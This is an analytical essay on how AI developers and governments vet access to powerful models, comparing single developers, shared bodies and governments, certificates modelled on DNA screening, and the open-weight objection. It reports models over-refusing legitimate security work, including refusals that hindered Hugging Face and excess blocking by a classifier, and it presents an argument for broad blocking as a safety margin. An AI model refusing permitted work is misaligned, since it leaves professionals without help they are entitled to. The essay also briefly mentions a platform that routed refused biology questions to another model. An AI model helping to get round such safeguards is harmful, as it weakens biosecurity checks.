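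The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions, but it was unclear which ones. The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable ended on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

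By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. The company had also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models, prompt warnings about serious *jailbreaks* (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), and computing power for government research.

Security teams abroad had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic first restored it only to US-based organizations that the federal government had approved, according to Newsday. Many Glasswing members were outside the United States. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had reportedly received the older Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The order didn't cover that model, so they could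 presumably keep using it.

Nationality is a poor test of whether someone will misuse a model. The order barred a Canadian who protects an Ohio hospital's network, but not an American extortionist. Companies may still have to collect information about users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check it.

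Vetting programs would make a similar order easier to carry out, because the developer has already seen many members' identity documents. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality in June, it could have cut off only foreigners' access to Fable. Fewer people would have been affected, but Congress might also have been less interested in the reasons for the order.

### The government's regular part

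US officials now take part in reviewing every new application for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest security tier, and they helped set up the program that lets biologists use Mythos models. Anthropic says it is working with officials to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

Anthropic doesn't name the agencies involved or explain who has the final say when it disagrees with them. This matters most to foreign applicants. A European power company that wants to test its own control systems with Specialized Access needs a review that involves another country's government, and it may have to tell that government which of its systems it considers weak.

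OpenAI has let officials decide more directly who gets a new model. In June the administration asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the first preview went only to partners the government had approved, according to Wingrove and Metz. OpenAI planned to release the model more widely within weeks. A government can approve a short list of large companies quickly, but it would need many more staff to approve thousands of security researchers as quickly.

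There seems to be no general US law that requires an AI developer to verify its customers or sets rules for refusing them. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those that trained certain large AI models. The proposal covered renting computers to build a model, rather than using a finished one. China's rules on AI-generated content have required many service providers to verify users' identities since 2023, for example through a phone number or identity card. The provider then knows who a user is, but not whether the user has a good reason to study a dangerous virus.

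Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out the process and the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argues that the June order met none of these conditions. The physician and commentator Céline Gounder also wants legal rules, but her reason is that Anthropic acted voluntarily when it blocked the five biology projects it described in September (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*).

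### Three possible gatekeepers

The table compares the three arrangements. No shared body yet clears customers for the main AI developers, so the middle column describes how one would probably work.

| | Each developer | A shared body | A government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What its own customers ask its models | Applications to several developers, but no prompts | Criminal and intelligence records, but few prompts |
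| Incentives | Earns money from the customers it approves | Needs both applicants' fees and developers' trust | Gets more blame for a bad approval than for a wrongful refusal |
| Speed | Days or weeks, repeated at each developer | One full review, then quick acceptance elsewhere | Often weeks or months |
| Privacy | Several companies hold the applicant's documents | One body holds them, which makes it an attractive target | Officials may learn of clients' weaknesses or unpublished research |
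| Liability | Set by the developer's own contract | Needs new contracts with developers and applicants | Usually difficult to sue |
| Accountability | Whatever appeal the developer offers | Depends on its rules and who runs it | Courts and legislators, with exceptions for national security |

No developer, shared body or government would know enough by itself. In one of Anthropic's September biology cases, a platform used a competitor's model for the questions that Claude would refuse. Neither developer could see the whole project, just as no single drug wholesaler could see all of a pharmacy's orders. A shared body might notice that the same person had applied to both companies, but it wouldn't know what he had asked their models. A government could demand both companies' logs if it had a reason to suspect him.

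Incentives also push the gatekeepers toward different mistakes. A developer may be lenient with a bank that spends millions, yet careless about refusing a freelance tester who pays very little. An official who approves a future attacker may face a public inquiry, while the testers he wrongly refuses will probably never learn who refused them, so he has good reason to be strict and slow. A shared body could become too lenient if it competed with others for applicants, or too slow if it had no competitors.

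It therefore makes sense to divide the work. A shared body could confirm an applicant's identity and professional standing, which don't depend on the model. The developer should decide what access the applicant gets, because it knows the model's capabilities and can monitor how the model is used. For the few most dangerous tiers, officials could check applicants against records that companies can't see. They would have to meet a deadline and give reasons that the applicant can challenge.

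Developers should also remain responsible for what happens after approval. Otherwise a developer could defend itself as Masters Pharmaceutical did, by pointing out that its customer had a valid registration. The shared body should pay for harm caused by skipping checks it promised to make.

### How DNA companies share approvals

Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with a similar problem for years. When a laboratory orders a sequence, screening software compares it with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it matches, the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate need for it. Many of the largest companies follow a common protocol through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. But each company still makes its own decision. A vaccine laboratory may therefore have to explain the same project to three suppliers, and a customer whom one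 supplier refuses can look for another that checks less carefully.

SecureDNA, a nonprofit that provides free screening, uses *exemption certificates* to avoid the repeated explanations. Suppose a laboratory has permission to work with a listed virus. Someone with authority over the work, such as a biosafety officer, issues a digital certificate that lists the sequences a researcher may order. The researcher attaches the certificate to an order and confirms it with a second form of login. The screening system verifies the certificate's signature and lets those sequences through, but still stops other dangerous ones.

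An AI developer could accept a similar certificate. For example, a biosafety officer might certify that two researchers may study a virus's surface protein until June, and any participating developer could verify the signature in seconds. Such a certificate would suit Anthropic's High-risk Use grants, which already cover one project at a time.

Deciding whether the certificate covers a question is harder than checking whether a DNA sequence matches one of its entries. A question about how the surface protein binds to human cells is probably within the project, but one about how the virus spreads between ferrets may not be. A classifier or a person has to judge, and two developers could reach different answers about the same certificate.

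A valid signature also doesn't show that the issuer was careful. A university's biosafety officer may hesitate to refuse a certificate to one of its famous professors. Developers that accepted the officer's certificates without vetting the officer would repeat DEA's mistake of registering pharmacies because they had a state license. Developers could limit this risk by accrediting issuers, testing them with invented applicants, and refusing all new certificates from any issuer that fails.

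Shared credentials may be most useful outside the large AI companies. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiers of access based on risk. Many of these tools, which include models that design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, come from university research groups. Such a group can hardly employ someone to check passports and call former employers, so it may have to choose between releasing a risky tool to everyone and keeping it private. A shared credential would let it give the tool to other researchers without building its own vetting program.

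SecureBio argues for building broadly similar biosecurity systems before a new model causes alarm, because policymakers often react to a single release or jailbreak. In the June order, for example, officials who wanted to restrict Fable quickly had no trusted list of users to exempt, so they restricted access by nationality.

### What two developers would need to agree on

If OpenAI approved a penetration testing firm and the firm asked Anthropic to accept that approval, the two companies would first have to agree on what the approval covers. Both use the word "red" for their tiers for offensive work, but the tiers have different entry requirements and permit different tasks. A common credential would need to describe the work itself, in terms such as "may develop exploits for systems whose owners have agreed to a test". Each company could then match that description to one of its own tiers.

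OpenAI and Anthropic would also each need to know how the other checks its applicants. Customs officials accompany their foreign counterparts on inspections before they recognize each other's traders. The two companies could exchange a sample of past decisions with the names removed, or send invented firms through each other's reviews. They would learn more from either method than from comparing their written requirements.

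The credential also has to belong to the right account. A firm approved by OpenAI would still have to prove that it controls the Anthropic account receiving access. Approval for an older model shouldn't automatically grant access to a much stronger one, because the first reviewer may have accepted weaker evidence when less was at stake.

The hardest part is responding when something goes wrong. If OpenAI suspends the firm because someone has stolen a login, Anthropic needs to know within minutes, since the thief may have logins for both services. But OpenAI may not yet know whether the firm did anything wrong. It could send a short notice identifying the affected credentials and the type of concern, and Anthropic could pause the riskiest access while it investigates for itself. If the warning turned out to be false, both companies would have to send a correction just as quickly.

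Finally, they would need legal advice, because competitors that jointly decide whom to refuse may break antitrust law. Each company should remain free to approve or reject any customer on its own.

### One mistake at every door

Sharing a credential changes the effect of errors even if the shared check is as accurate as separate ones. Suppose each review admits 10 percent of malicious applicants and refuses 5 percent of honest ones, and that two developers' errors are independent. The table shows what happens to someone who applies to both.

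| | Two separate reviews | One shared review |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicant gains access to at least one developer | 19% | 10% |
| Malicious applicant gains access to both | 1% | 10% |
| Honest applicant gains access to neither | 0.25% | 5% |

A shared review gives a malicious applicant fewer chances to pass, but one who passes gets into both services. An honest applicant's chance of being shut out of both rises from one in 400 to one in 20. The real difference would be smaller, because two developers that review applicants separately but ask for the same documents will often refuse the same people.

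The shared body could let a refused applicant apply directly to each developer. That would help nearly all the honest people the body had wrongly refused, but it would also give a malicious applicant three chances, raising the chance of at least one success to 27 percent. A reasonable compromise is to offer the direct route at first only for lower tiers, where a mistake does less harm.

### Who is excluded, and why

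Independent researchers can get only Anthropic's lowest security tier, presumably because someone who works alone can't easily meet the higher tiers' conditions. An established organization, such as a bug bounty company, could sponsor them by supplying a managed computer and taking responsibility for their work.

Applicants in some countries face an obstacle they can't remove, because Anthropic considers a country's laws, the risk of diversion, and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. Its criteria don't list countries, so an applicant may not know in advance whether applying is worthwhile. The concern about coercion is reasonable, because a government can order even an honest firm to cooperate. But customers abroad have similar reasons to worry about the United States, whose government cut them off from Fable without warning.

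A firm in an excluded country might still benefit indirectly. Under the rules for managed services, an approved firm elsewhere could use Claude to examine the excluded firm's software and give it a list of flaws. The excluded firm could then fix them without access to the model, but it would have to show its code to an outsider, which some companies can't do.

Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, who may repurpose the capabilities. This isn't a ban, and it shouldn't affect a firm with one police contract among 50 commercial ones. But a company that protects military hospitals from ransomware may find it hard to show that its work differs from an attack unit's.

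OpenAI is more open to defense users, at least in biology. Its June biodefense plan lists national laboratories and defense-science organizations among the users it wants to help, and OpenAI has opened a separate route for government partners. A defense contractor that Anthropic turns away might therefore find help at OpenAI. With a single gatekeeper, the contractor would have no alternative, and the gatekeeper's policy might reflect a dispute that has nothing to do with the applicant. In March, for example, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two failed to agree on limits to military use.

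Small laboratories have trouble for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to have an organizational affiliation, the authority to apply for the organization, and a purpose that fits the organization's mission. A large university has an office that handles such forms, while a new company with three scientists may not yet have much of a record to check its purpose against. OpenAI accepts smaller companies in its biodefense program, but only for defensive projects.

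Some critics doubt that the danger justifies this much restriction. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, the pseudonymous writer Cremieux accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence that its models are good at biology. He fears that these claims will lead to harsh regulation and delay new treatments. Anthropic's protein designs, which outside organizations have tested, are some evidence of skill at biology. But skill at designing medicines doesn't show how much a model would help someone make a weapon, and Anthropic withholds many details that would help outsiders judge this.

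Anthropic defends its broad blocking as a safety margin that lets fewer dangerous requests through and allowed it to release Fable 5 sooner. The burden falls mostly on professionals whose work looks dangerous and who can't get into an access program.

Better safeguards on the ordinary models would help these people without any vetting. With Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reduced wrongful blocks on cybersecurity work by 60 percent, partly by letting everyone use the model to find software vulnerabilities. It still restricts exploit development. An independent researcher who mainly looks for vulnerabilities now needs the program much less than she did in June.

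### Do open-weight models make vetting pointless?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and nobody can vet the people who download them. A patient attacker could skip the application and wait for an open model to catch up. In the meantime, the restrictions hinder honest defenders, as Hugging Face found in July when leading models refused to help it respond to an attack.

This objection is right about anything an open-weight model can already do well. A criminal who can get a working exploit from Kimi gains little by deceiving Anthropic's reviewers, so the review mainly takes up honest people's time. The objection is less convincing for work that only the strongest models can do. Kimi K2.7 reproduced Fable's demonstration in June, but Anthropic describes that demonstration as routine defensive work that didn't involve Mythos-level abilities.

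Developers could apply this distinction to their own models. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by *capability gain*, or how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what widely available tools can do. The same measure would suit access tiers. Every few months, a developer could test the best open-weight models on the tasks that each tier unlocks, and lower the entry requirements for any task those models do about as well as its own. The test should count only what a typical attacker could achieve with the open-weight models, since some of them need expensive computers and expert users.

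The main reply to the objection is that a delay gives defenders time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months, and SecureBio credits early access with giving defenders time to find and protect exposed systems.

How much a delay helps depends on who gets access during it. Suppose attackers will have an equally good model in *D* months, and defenders who have access repair half of their remaining flaws every *h* months. If approval takes *w* months and covers a share *a* of all the flaws, the share repaired before the attackers catch up is

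*a* × (1 − 2<sup>−(*D* − *w*)/*h*</sup>).

With a six-month delay, a four-month repair time and immediate approval, defenders responsible for half of the flaws repair 32 percent of all flaws. If approval takes three months, they repair 20 percent. With immediate approval, doubling the delay to 12 months raises the share from 32 to 44 percent, while keeping the delay at six months but approving defenders responsible for 80 percent of the flaws raises it to 52 percent.

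These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out new flaws and users who never install the repairs. But the formula shows why developers that rely on the delay argument should worry about slow reviews and about defenders who are left out. Giving access to a small firm that maintains widely used software may matter more than giving it to another large bank. Repair time matters too, since finding flaws is no longer the slow part.

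The argument is weaker in biology, where some defenses take much longer to deploy than a software patch. OpenAI wants trusted partners to build strong defenses before less responsible people can use similar models. Six months may be enough to improve software that detects outbreaks, but it is rarely enough to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine.

Someone with an open-weight model still needs a laboratory, materials and often synthetic DNA. DNA companies can refuse a customer whichever model wrote the instructions, so their customer checks remain useful after open-weight models catch up. But those checks have gaps, as Gounder notes, and they fail if the customer can order the same sequence from a company that doesn't screen.
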